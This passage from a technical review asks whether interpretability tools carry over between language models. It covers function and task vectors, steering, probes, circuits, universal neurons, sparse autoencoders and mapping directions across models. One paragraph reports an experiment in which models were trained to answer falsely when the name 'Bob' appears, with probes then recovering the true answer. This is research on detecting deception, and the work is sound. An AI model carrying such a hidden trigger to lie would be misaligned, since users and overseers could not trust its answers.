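1. Run the model on prompts with ten examples each, and average the output of every attention head.
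2. Give the model prompts with randomly paired examples, substitute one head's average at a time, and measure how far this restores the right answer.
3. Add up the averages of the $n$ heads that helped most.
4. Add the sum, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the residual stream at one layer while the model answers a prompt with no examples.

A *task vector* is simpler than a function vector. The experimenter copies one layer's activation from a prompt with five examples and substitutes it for the same layer's activation in a prompt with none. Both methods depend on the model responding to the vector at some layer. Function vectors also depend on a small group of heads carrying the task.

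Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They left the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families out of the task-vector experiments because of changes in the software library, so even getting a method to run on a new model can take work. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from English for four languages. For each model and task, they compared the steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples instead. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached various fractions of the five-example accuracy.

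| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings more than doubled the share of pairings in which function vectors reached the 90% mark, so a study that reports only the default settings can make a method look much worse than it is. Even after the search, nearly half of the pairings fell short of that mark, and a quarter didn't get halfway.

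These figures also overstate how well the methods work. The "default" row uses the best layer for each pairing, so fixing the layer in advance could only have lowered its figures. The full search tries eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings per task in a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues took the best score on the same 50 questions they used for testing, so some of those wins will be luck.

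A few heads were enough to carry the task for some pairings of model and task, but not for others. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translation out of English also generally needed many heads. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models with at least 13 billion parameters.

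Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the variation to the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size, the type of attention, or several other design choices. They lacked the resources to train models that differ in only one respect, so the reason for the variation is still unknown.

### One recipe on 11 models

The within-model results of Armstrong and colleagues look much better. Before transferring any direction between models, they built each tool separately in each of their 11 models. The tools included the refusal direction and two that only read activations.

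The sentiment probe is the difference between the mean activations on 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. A new review counts as positive if its activation falls on the positive side of the midpoint between the two means. To find the correctness direction, the experimenter takes 50 questions with known answers, subtracts the average activation on each question's wrong answers from the activation on its right answer, and averages these differences over the questions. For a new question, the tool picks the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction. Both tools read activations three-quarters of the way up each model's layers, and the prompt wording is the same for every model.

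| Tool | Test | Result inside each model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment probe | 500 reviews | 67% to 96% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Correctness direction | TruthfulQA, 400 questions | Rises in all 11 models, from 29%–47% to 66%–85% |
| Correctness direction | ARC, 500 science questions | Gains at least 5 points in 9 of 11 models |

Nine of the 11 sentiment probes were at least 90% accurate, and only one, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell below 80%. The correctness direction missed the five-point criterion on ARC in the two smallest models, gaining four points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and losing three in Llama-3.2-1B. The settings were fixed, so the tools worked as published in nearly every model. The TruthfulQA gains look larger than they should because the baseline, the model's own scoring of the options, doesn't use the 50 labelled questions.

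These results differ from those of Da Silva and colleagues partly because the two studies used different thresholds for success. Armstrong and colleagues counted refusal steering as working if it made a model refuse about half of the harmless prompts. If the threshold is 90% and each model is steered at its best strength at the depth they used, 8 of the 11 models pass. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly misses at 88%, while Llama-3.2-1B reaches 50% and Mistral-7B 20%. Refusal steering still has a better record than function vectors, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

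The methods' assumptions probably matter more, because a method that relies on less of a model's internal organisation has fewer ways to fail when that organisation changes. DoLa requires the probability of a true answer to grow in a particular way from layer to layer, and function vectors require a task to be encoded in a few attention heads. The difference of means requires only that texts with a property differ from texts without it in a fairly consistent direction, wherever in the model that difference arises.

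The choice of concepts also made success more likely for Armstrong and colleagues, because earlier studies had already found that refusal, sentiment and correctness could be read as directions in other models. Braun's 36 behaviours were not selected this way, and steering them often backfired within a single model. The results from 11 models are therefore good evidence that tools for these three concepts can be rebuilt in new models, but weaker evidence that tools for other concepts can be.

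### Models that are not standard transformers

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods mostly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. Other designs change the parts of the model that researchers examine with some of these methods.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV, which are recurrent networks. A transformer's attention draws on every earlier token directly, while a recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, that it updates at each token. Both architectures have a residual stream, which is nearly all the three methods need.

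Paulo and colleagues tested steering with difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and a wish to survive. They compared Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of the answer matching the behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It barely affected several behaviours in either model, including sycophancy and refusal. A 7-billion-parameter RWKV model also responded less than a Llama 2 model of the same size on some behaviours, but its response was more consistent across layers and steering strengths. Steering worked best in the middle layers of all the models.

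They expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer, because the state offers a second place to intervene. Steering through the state worked, but combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect only a little.

The second method was the *tuned lens*, which improves on the logit lens by training a small correction for each layer. Its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, though, it returned the token the model had just read instead of predicting the next one. Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, so an activation that has hardly changed decodes to the token it came from. A user who did not know this could misread what the early layers are doing.

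The third experiment, the closest to practical use, tested whether a probe could find the true answer while a model was giving a false one. Paulo and colleagues trained copies of Mamba and BTLM to answer falsely when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and truthfully when "Alice" did. They then fitted probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A difference-of-means probe averaged 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM over 11 tasks. Scores varied far more between tasks (from 0.49 to 0.98 in Mamba and from 0.54 to 0.97 in BTLM) than between the two architectures, and the two worst tasks were the same in both.

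Paulo and colleagues conclude that the methods largely work on recurrent networks without special adaptation. They did not test any circuit methods, which are the most likely to depend on attention heads. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) predicts that circuit analysis will also carry over to Mamba, because sparse autoencoders found closely matching features in Mamba and in the transformer Pythia. This prediction rests on a similarity score that could be inflated, since each of Mamba's 12,288 features could be matched to any of the 32,768 features in the Pythia dictionary.

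Researchers have also started to build tools for the new designs. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that limit performance in Mamba-type models and multiplied them by a constant. This raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. They then changed the architecture to remove these bottlenecks and retrained it from scratch. The new version did better on long texts, which supports their diagnosis.

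Mixture-of-experts models, which include many current systems, are a smaller departure from the standard transformer. In these transformers, a router sends each token through a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that difference-of-means steering works in three open models of this kind despite the routing.

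Diffusion language models are a bigger change. They start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, and every position can see both earlier and later ones. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the effect of steering may then depend on the step as well as the token's position, which gives the experimenter one more setting to choose. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) adds its mean-difference vector at every step, as a baseline for steering with sparse autoencoders, so mean-difference steering can at least be run on these models.

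Hybrid models, which mix attention with recurrent layers, are a larger gap in the evidence. Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena, an early hybrid, because its attention layers did not fit their definition of a recurrent network. Hybrids keep a residual stream, which is a reason to expect probes and steering vectors to work on them, but this is inferred from models that use only attention or only recurrent layers.

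Differences among ordinary transformers can matter too, at least for methods that work on single attention heads. In many newer models, several heads share some of their computation to save memory, a design called grouped-query attention. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that intervening on the most influential single head changed 43% to 63% of answers in models with the older design but only 20% in those with grouped queries. Much of the published work on heads used the older design, so its methods may find weaker effects in newer models. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether this design choice explained their results and found no pattern, but they measured the combined effect of sets of heads. The two results are compatible if newer models spread the same work over more heads.

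### A check before steering

Since steering fails for some concepts even in models where it works for others, it would help to know in advance. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual activation differences agree with one another, and an experimenter has these differences to hand before steering anything. If $d_1,\dots,d_N$ are the differences for the $N$ pairs of texts and $\bar d$ is their average, which is also the steering vector, the check is the average cosine similarity

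$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i,\bar d).$$

The toy differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1) have similarities of 1, 0.89 and 0.89 to their average, which gives a score of 0.93. The differences (6, 0), (−1, 4) and (1, −4) have similarities of 1, −0.24 and 0.24 to theirs, which gives a score of 0.33. Both sets have the same average and therefore the same steering vector, but the lower score shows that the differences in the second set point in less consistent directions.

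A second check asks how well the two groups of texts separate along the steering direction. Project all the activations onto it, and divide the distance between the group averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Across the 36 behaviours, both scores predicted how well steering worked. For the six behaviours that responded best, steering backfired on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, depending on the style of the training prompts.

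Braun's thesis also shows that these checks can mislead if researchers look for separation along the wrong line. A classifier trained to tell the groups apart could separate them fully even for behaviours that steered badly.

The other mistake is to compare agreement scores across different styles of prompt. When Braun put an instruction before each question, telling the model to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector. Yet these vectors steered no better than those from other styles of prompt. Every pair contained the same instructions, so the differences probably agreed in part because they all reflected those instructions. A high score is therefore informative only when compared with scores from prompts of the same style.

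The checks require almost no extra compute because they reuse activations that the method needs anyway, so an experimenter could run them at every layer of a new model before generating any steered answers. But Braun and colleagues tested them at only one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using them to rank behaviours within that model. Their results don't show what score would be high enough in a different model, so anyone steering one would still have to measure the effect directly.

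## Which findings reappear in other models?

The universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", comes from research on image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Zoom In* as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The other two are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits.

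Their evidence for it was a few simple features. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, in several image models with different architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal and said researchers would have to show that the same features form in many models, and then that similar weights connect them. Correlated activations aren't enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs respond to many of the same pictures.

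Olah and colleagues thought circuits research would still be worthwhile if universality were false, but that different research would then make sense. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for them in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If it were partly true, some lessons would transfer and others would have to be learned again for each model. Later research on language models mostly points to this middle case, so it matters which findings transfer.

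### Circuits across training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In "greater-than", it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the other two, it has to choose a pronoun that fits a name and a verb form that fits its subject.

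They found each circuit in three steps:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that makes it prefer a wrong answer, for instance by swapping the names.
2. Estimate, for every connection between two components, how much worse the model would do if that connection carried the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Search for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carry the corrupted signal.

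They then scored the attention heads in each circuit on four jobs that earlier studies had described. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. Successor heads raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday". Name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat.

Heads with these functions formed at similar points in training across model sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Later in training, some heads performed their function more weakly or stopped, and other heads took over, but the overall algorithm for identifying indirect objects stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components to carry it out. The number of components could fluctuate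 a lot during training even when the algorithm did not change.

The jobs that attention heads do and the algorithm recur in Pythia, but the particular heads and their number do not. Only two of the four tasks, indirect objects and greater-than, support the claim of a shared algorithm, because the circuits for pronouns and verbs consist mostly of feed-forward layers, and nobody has a good account of what those layers do in general. Tigges and colleagues also scored heads only for jobs that were already known, so they could have missed a job that exists only in the larger models.

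Copy-suppression heads affect the indirect-object task differently outside the Pythia family. In GPT-2 small, they make the model worse at the task because they lower the probability of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the probability of the wrong name. Someone who knew only the GPT-2 circuit could correctly identify such a head in Pythia but wrongly expect it to hurt performance. This fits with the low congruity scores Sun and Toneva found between the two families on the same task.

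*Mechanistic Analysis of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers, and found a similar split. The circuit was highly consistent across the Qwen family, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Models in one family usually share much of their design and training data, which may be why their circuits agree, but neither study can separate the effects of design from those of training data.

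### Circuit tracing in open models

*Circuit tracing* works on a single prompt, whereas the circuit searches above need a task and a matching set of corrupted prompts. Researchers first train *transcoders*, sparse networks that imitate the model's feed-forward layers using only a few active features at a time. They then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. Anthropic researchers first used these graphs on their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and described mechanisms for multi-step reasoning, planning, and holding back made-up answers.

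*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that several groups rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. When Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for instance, features for Texas become active first, then features that promote "Austin". The graph also has paths that run straight from Dallas to Austin. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model has features that track where a clause ends, and changing these features' activity changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence.

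This is good evidence that the method transfers but weaker evidence that the findings do, because Lindsey and colleagues describe individual cases and don't count how many of Haiku's mechanisms also appear in other models. They also note that the mechanisms found in small models are often less interesting. This is surely partly because a model has no circuit for something it can't do, so planning in Haiku may have no counterpart in Gemma-2-2B.

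Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds in general. The transcoders also affect what the graph looks like. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show what looks like a lookup table. When Goodfire traced the greater-than task in GPT-2, the result differed somewhat from an earlier circuit study of the same task. It included a feature that promotes even numbers when the input is odd, which doesn't help the model find a later year. If two tools can give different pictures of the same model, then a difference between the graphs of two models doesn't establish that the models work differently.

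### Attention heads under one protocol

Comparisons are cleaner when the same researchers run the same procedure on every model. Zheng and Shi (2026) did this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* for *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of models to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when those words don't answer the question. For example, putting "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is" makes a model more likely to say "Tokyo". An earlier study found attention heads whose removal reduces this effect and concluded that different kinds of fact mostly involve different heads.

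Zheng and Shi tested that conclusion with 19 kinds of fact, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects. They measured how much the distracting sentence lowered the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, and what share of that loss they recovered by switching off a set of heads. If the preference falls from 4 to 1 and then rises to 2.5, the recovery is 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 80 heads chosen on a mixture of all 19 kinds worked about as well as switching off heads chosen separately for each kind, with average recoveries of 1.46 and 1.40. Switching off random heads gave a recovery slightly below zero. A recovery above 1 means that the model favoured the right answer more strongly than it did without the distraction. Switching off the chosen heads did not damage the model's ability to complete ordinary facts.

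They then repeated the main analyses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares the mixed set of 80 heads with sets chosen using one broad family of facts. It also shows how well heads chosen using one kind of fact work on other kinds.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads shared by the mixed and family sets | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Expected by chance | 6 | 6 | 8 |
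| Recovery on an unrelated kind of fact (set to 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery on a related kind | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Recovery on the same kind | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.61 |

All three models show much the same pattern, with a large shared core of heads and smaller additions that depend on the kind of fact. Zheng and Shi also stress that searches on single kinds of fact found nearly all the heads in the mixed set again, 75 of 80 in Llama and 79 of 80 in each of the other models. But chance could explain much of this. Llama has 1,024 heads, and 19 random sets of 80 would together include about 63 of any given 80. The overlaps in the table are better evidence because they are five to seven times what chance would give.

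In a second case, *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) studied how base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, translate between English and ten other languages. The researchers gave each model five example translations, then spoiled them by using either correct translations in a mixture of languages or sentences in the right language that were unrelated to the originals. The researchers then restored one attention head's normal output at a time and measured how much more likely the correct translation became.

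Different heads mattered for the two kinds of damage. One small group carries information about which language to write in, and another carries the instruction to preserve the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, 13% of the heads that ranked in the top 5% for either job did so for both (a Jaccard index of 0.13). The same few heads stood out for all 20 translation directions. When Lasnier and colleagues added the average output of about 1% of the heads for each job, the model translated about as well without instructions as it normally did with them. They report the same separation between the two groups of heads in the other model families.

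The function vectors of Da Silva and colleagues generally needed many heads to translate out of English. But a function vector is added at a single layer, while Lasnier and colleagues added each head's output at its own layer for every word the model generated. Whether a few heads are enough for translation in a given model may therefore depend on how one tests it.

The same organisation recurs across models in both 2026 studies. Neither study claims that a particular head in one model corresponds to a particular head in another, and anyone who wants to use the result in a new model has to run the search again.

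### Individual neurons

Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the residual stream, computes one number, passes it through a non-linear function and adds a vector scaled by the result back to the stream. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, we can't freely rotate neurons as we can rotate the residual stream. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a neuron in one model has a counterpart in another, even though the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

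Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked this under about the most favourable conditions possible. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed and recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they looked for the neuron $j$ in each other model $m$ whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation will turn up by luck among so many neurons, so they subtracted the best match they could find after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer:

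$$\text{excess}_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with real neurons and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with mixed ones. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixed ones, its excess is 0.6. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the cut-off. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.2%, in GPT-2 small. The cut-off is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result makes a catalogue of neurons that applies across models unlikely. If almost 99% of neurons have no close counterpart in a model with the same architecture and data, we can't expect one in a new model from another company.

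The few universal neurons are unusually easy to understand. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, or to topics such as medicine. Eighteen letters of the alphabet each have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% three-quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. These shares are slightly higher than the one Gurnee and colleagues found for the same architecture, probably in part because Nandan and colleagues compared two models at a time, so a neuron needed a good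 match in only one other model. The choice of cut-off for a good match has a larger effect. The final share is 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6.

They also found that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small could do without about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which would be remarkable if other researchers confirmed it. Much of the change came from switching off universal neurons in the first layer, so the result may have more to do with early processing of single words than with universal neurons in general.

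The kinds of neurons found at each depth recur much better. Gurnee and colleagues looked at which tokens each neuron's output makes more or less likely. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related group of tokens, such as years. The last layers shift suddenly towards neurons that *lower* the probability of such a group. All five copies of the model showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters largely did too. We can therefore predict fairly well what kinds of neurons the last layers of a similar model will contain, although we can't predict any individual neuron.

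Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a comparable result in two models trained on computer code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and imports, Wilam recorded which neurons were active whenever the element appeared in its proper role. Each element's score is the share of these neurons that were not active when its keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a variable name. The elements ranked similarly by score in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, these neurons were most distinctive around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

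Wilam concludes that the same programming-language elements get their own circuitry in different models, but at different depths. Elements with ambiguous keywords tend to score low, so the similarity may partly reflect how the programming languages are written. Wilam also used the same fixed cut-off to count neurons as active in both models. Activations can differ greatly in scale between models, so some of the difference in depth could come from the cut-off. Two models are also too few to determine what causes the difference.

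### Sparse features and the seed problem

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to compare models by their sparse autoencoder features instead. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, trained autoencoders on different models, paired features whose activity correlated, and found significant similarity between the resulting sets. This matching supports a weaker claim than the title suggests. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that it works only if the models split text into the same tokens, and that it finds partners for only a minority of features.

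Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that, even on a single model, autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learned partly different dictionaries of features. Ognev and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that most features differ between separately trained autoencoders, even when only the seed changes.

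This matters for any comparison of two models, because a feature that doesn't reappear when we train a second autoencoder on the *same* model is unlikely to reappear in a different one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two dictionaries for model A share 40% of their features, while a dictionary for A and one for model B share 35%. Nearly all of the mismatch between A and B would have been there even if B had been another copy of A, so the 35% alone isn't evidence that the models are mostly different. The relevant evidence is the gap between 35% and 40%, which we can't calculate without the same-model figure.

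The features may be real despite the seed result. A model may represent more concepts than the dictionary has room for, in which case each autoencoder learns a different subset. Or there may be several equally good ways to divide the same information, such as one feature for all rhymes on "-ent" or separate features for words ending in "-nt" and "-en". In either case, "model A has feature 4,711" is a claim about both the model and one particular dictionary, and only the part about the model could carry over to another model.

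SharedSAE avoids matching by training one dictionary for several models at once. Ognev and colleagues used four base models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because these models split text differently, the researchers cut each text into stretches that end at the same place for all four. Each model has its own encoder, which turns the model's activation into feature strengths, and its own decoder, which turns feature strengths back into an activation. Feature 100 is the same dictionary entry for every model, but each decoder gives it a different direction.

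Two parts of the training push the models to use the entries in the same way. First, the training selects one set of active features for all four models, half the time based on all of them and otherwise based on one chosen at random. Second, each model's feature strengths must allow the other models' decoders to rebuild those other models' activations.

The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83% for autoencoders trained on each model separately. When features were selected separately for each model, the correlation between a feature's strength in one model and its strength in the others was 1.8 times as high as for separately trained autoencoders matched afterwards. Descriptions written once for the shared features fitted the individual models about as well as descriptions written for separate autoencoders, at least among those that passed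 a test of clarity. After training the dictionary, the researchers could add new models without changing it, by training only an encoder and a decoder.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* applies a similar approach to circuits in image models. For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features were enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy.

These results are partial evidence for universality, because they show that models from different families have enough in common for one dictionary to describe them all with little loss. But the training of SharedSAE rewards agreement between models, so examining the four models separately might not turn up the same features. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. The seed problem also remains, since many other dictionaries might fit the four models about equally well.

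### The same solution or a different one?

Whether a finding reappears in other models depends on how detailed the description of it is. The clearest example is the small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on group operations. All of them seemed to multiply matrices, but the matrices came from different families (irreducible representations) in different networks.

The six rearrangements of three objects are a simple example. One representation assigns +1 to the three that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the three that take an odd number. Combining two rearrangements multiplies their signs, so two odd ones make an even one. The sign of the combined rearrangement narrows the result from six options to three. Another representation treats the objects as the corners of a triangle and assigns each rearrangement the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates or reflects the triangle to match,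 which identifies the result exactly. If one network uses only the triangle matrices and another uses both representations, they share the general method of multiplying matrices but differ in which matrices they use.

We can also describe the use of signs without matrices, which is a further complication. The even rearrangements form a *subgroup*: combining two of them always gives another. The odd ones form a *coset* of it, meaning the set we get by combining one fixed rearrangement with every member of the subgroup. A network that only tracks which of these two sets each input belongs to does exactly the same thing as a network that multiplies signs.

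The two descriptions can differ for larger groups, and researchers have disagreed about which is right. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded that they work with subgroups and cosets, contrary to the account of Chughtai and colleagues. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both accounts had missed and proposed a description meant to unite them.

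Researchers can still disagree about the algorithm these networks use, even though the networks are tiny and their task has a complete mathematical theory. Claims that two large language models share an algorithm therefore deserve some caution. When one description fits many networks, they probably have something in common, but the description can still be wrong about what that is. Networks may also solve the same task in quite different ways, as small networks did in other studies that Gurnee and colleagues cite.

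### Which findings recur

| Finding | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| Heads with a certain job | Yes, across sizes in Pythia; the effect on a task can reverse in another family |
| Algorithm for a simple task | Often within a family, less reliably between families |
| Division of labour among heads | Yes, in the three families tested for entrainment and for translation |
| Mix of neuron types by depth | Yes, in GPT-2 medium and Pythia |
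| Which head does the job, and how many | No, and both can change during training |
| Layer at which a concept is most distinct | No, in the two code models compared |
| Individual neurons | About 1% to 6%, even between copies that differ only in their seed |
| Individual sparse features | Mostly not, even between autoencoders for one model; a jointly trained dictionary can fit several models |

Findings about what a model does internally tend to recur in other models, but which part does it mostly varies. Induction heads are an exception, and Trott's explanation is that their job can be defined in terms of tokens. The same tends to be true of the other individual parts that recur, such as neurons for single letters.

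Some of this pattern is to be expected, because vague claims recur more easily than precise ones. "The model has components that help it translate" would be true of every model that can translate, so we would learn nothing from confirming it in a new one. The most useful findings recur even though they could easily have failed to. For example, the same heads could have handled both language and meaning, and the neurons that lower probabilities could have been spread evenly across the layers.

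Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and from tasks that fit in a sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model in these comparisons, and researchers could reproduce only the simpler findings from it in the small open models. For complex behaviour such as planning or deception, we have no comparable evidence that a mechanism found in one model exists in another.

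## Can a direction found in one model be carried into another?

Unrelated models don't share coordinates, so a direction from one needs a fitted map to work in the other. The advantage of translating a direction this way is that it requires no labeled data for the target model. A direction may transfer between two versions of the same model without a map.

### Reuse between versions of one model

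An assistant model starts with the same residual stream coordinates as its base model, and further training doesn't require them to rotate, so directions found in the base model may still work in the assistant. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model may carry over too. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, cite a 2024 paper by Kissane and colleagues titled *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*.

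Sadeghi and Becker predicted steering effects by assuming that only the part of a steering vector along the difference of means changes the behaviour. This gives a rough estimate of how much effect a vector would lose if the direction shifted slightly between model versions. At the same strength, a vector at an angle $\theta$ to the new model's own direction would keep $\cos\theta$ of the effect, which is 91% at 25 degrees and 50% at 60. Within single models, their predictions closely followed the shape of the measured curves, but they were often much too low in Gemma.

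Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model with the same architecture that had learned to reason at length before answering. Their 470 test items covered 11 types of bias, such as base-rate neglect and framing effects. They added the direction at only one fixed strength, so another strength might have preserved some of the effect.

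Armstrong and colleagues measured how much of a direction's effect is lost when it is carried from a base model to its own instruction-tuned version. They tested four such pairs and converted the directions with a fitted map instead of reusing them unchanged. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the base models' directions had 90% of the effect of the tuned models' own directions for sentiment, 85% for TruthfulQA and 44% for the ARC science questions. Adding more suitable texts to the fitting data raised these figures to 101%, 99% and 80%. Some of the loss therefore came from the map, but even between closely related models the effect did not always carry over fully.

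### How translation works

Translation takes five steps:

1. Collect a set of texts. They need no labels.
2. Run the source and the target on every text and record both activations at the last token. Reading only the last token avoids the problem that models split text differently. Armstrong and colleagues read both models at the same relative depth, while Chen and colleagues picked the target layer that correlated best with the source layer.
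3. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activation from the source's.
4. Send the source direction through the map and rescale the result to suit the target.
5. Use it in the target, and compare it with the native direction and with random ones.

If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the source's and the target's activations on text $i$, the map predicts $y_i\approx Wx_i+b$. The usual way to fit it is *ridge regression*, which chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

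$$\sum_i\|y_i-Wx_i-b\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ small, which stops the map from fitting noise. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset $b$ cancels and the map sends a source direction $\delta$ to $W\delta$.

For example, suppose three texts give activations of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the source and (0, −1, 1), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 2, 1) in the target. Each step of 1 along the source's first axis goes with a step of 1.5 along the target's second axis. Ignoring the small effect of the penalty, the map therefore turns a source direction (2, 0) into (0, 3, 0), even though the two models have different widths. The source's second coordinate is 1 for every text, so the data contain no information about what a change in it would correspond to in the target, and the map turns (0, 2) into zero.

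To score a translated direction, Armstrong and colleagues define its *recovery* as

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0},$$

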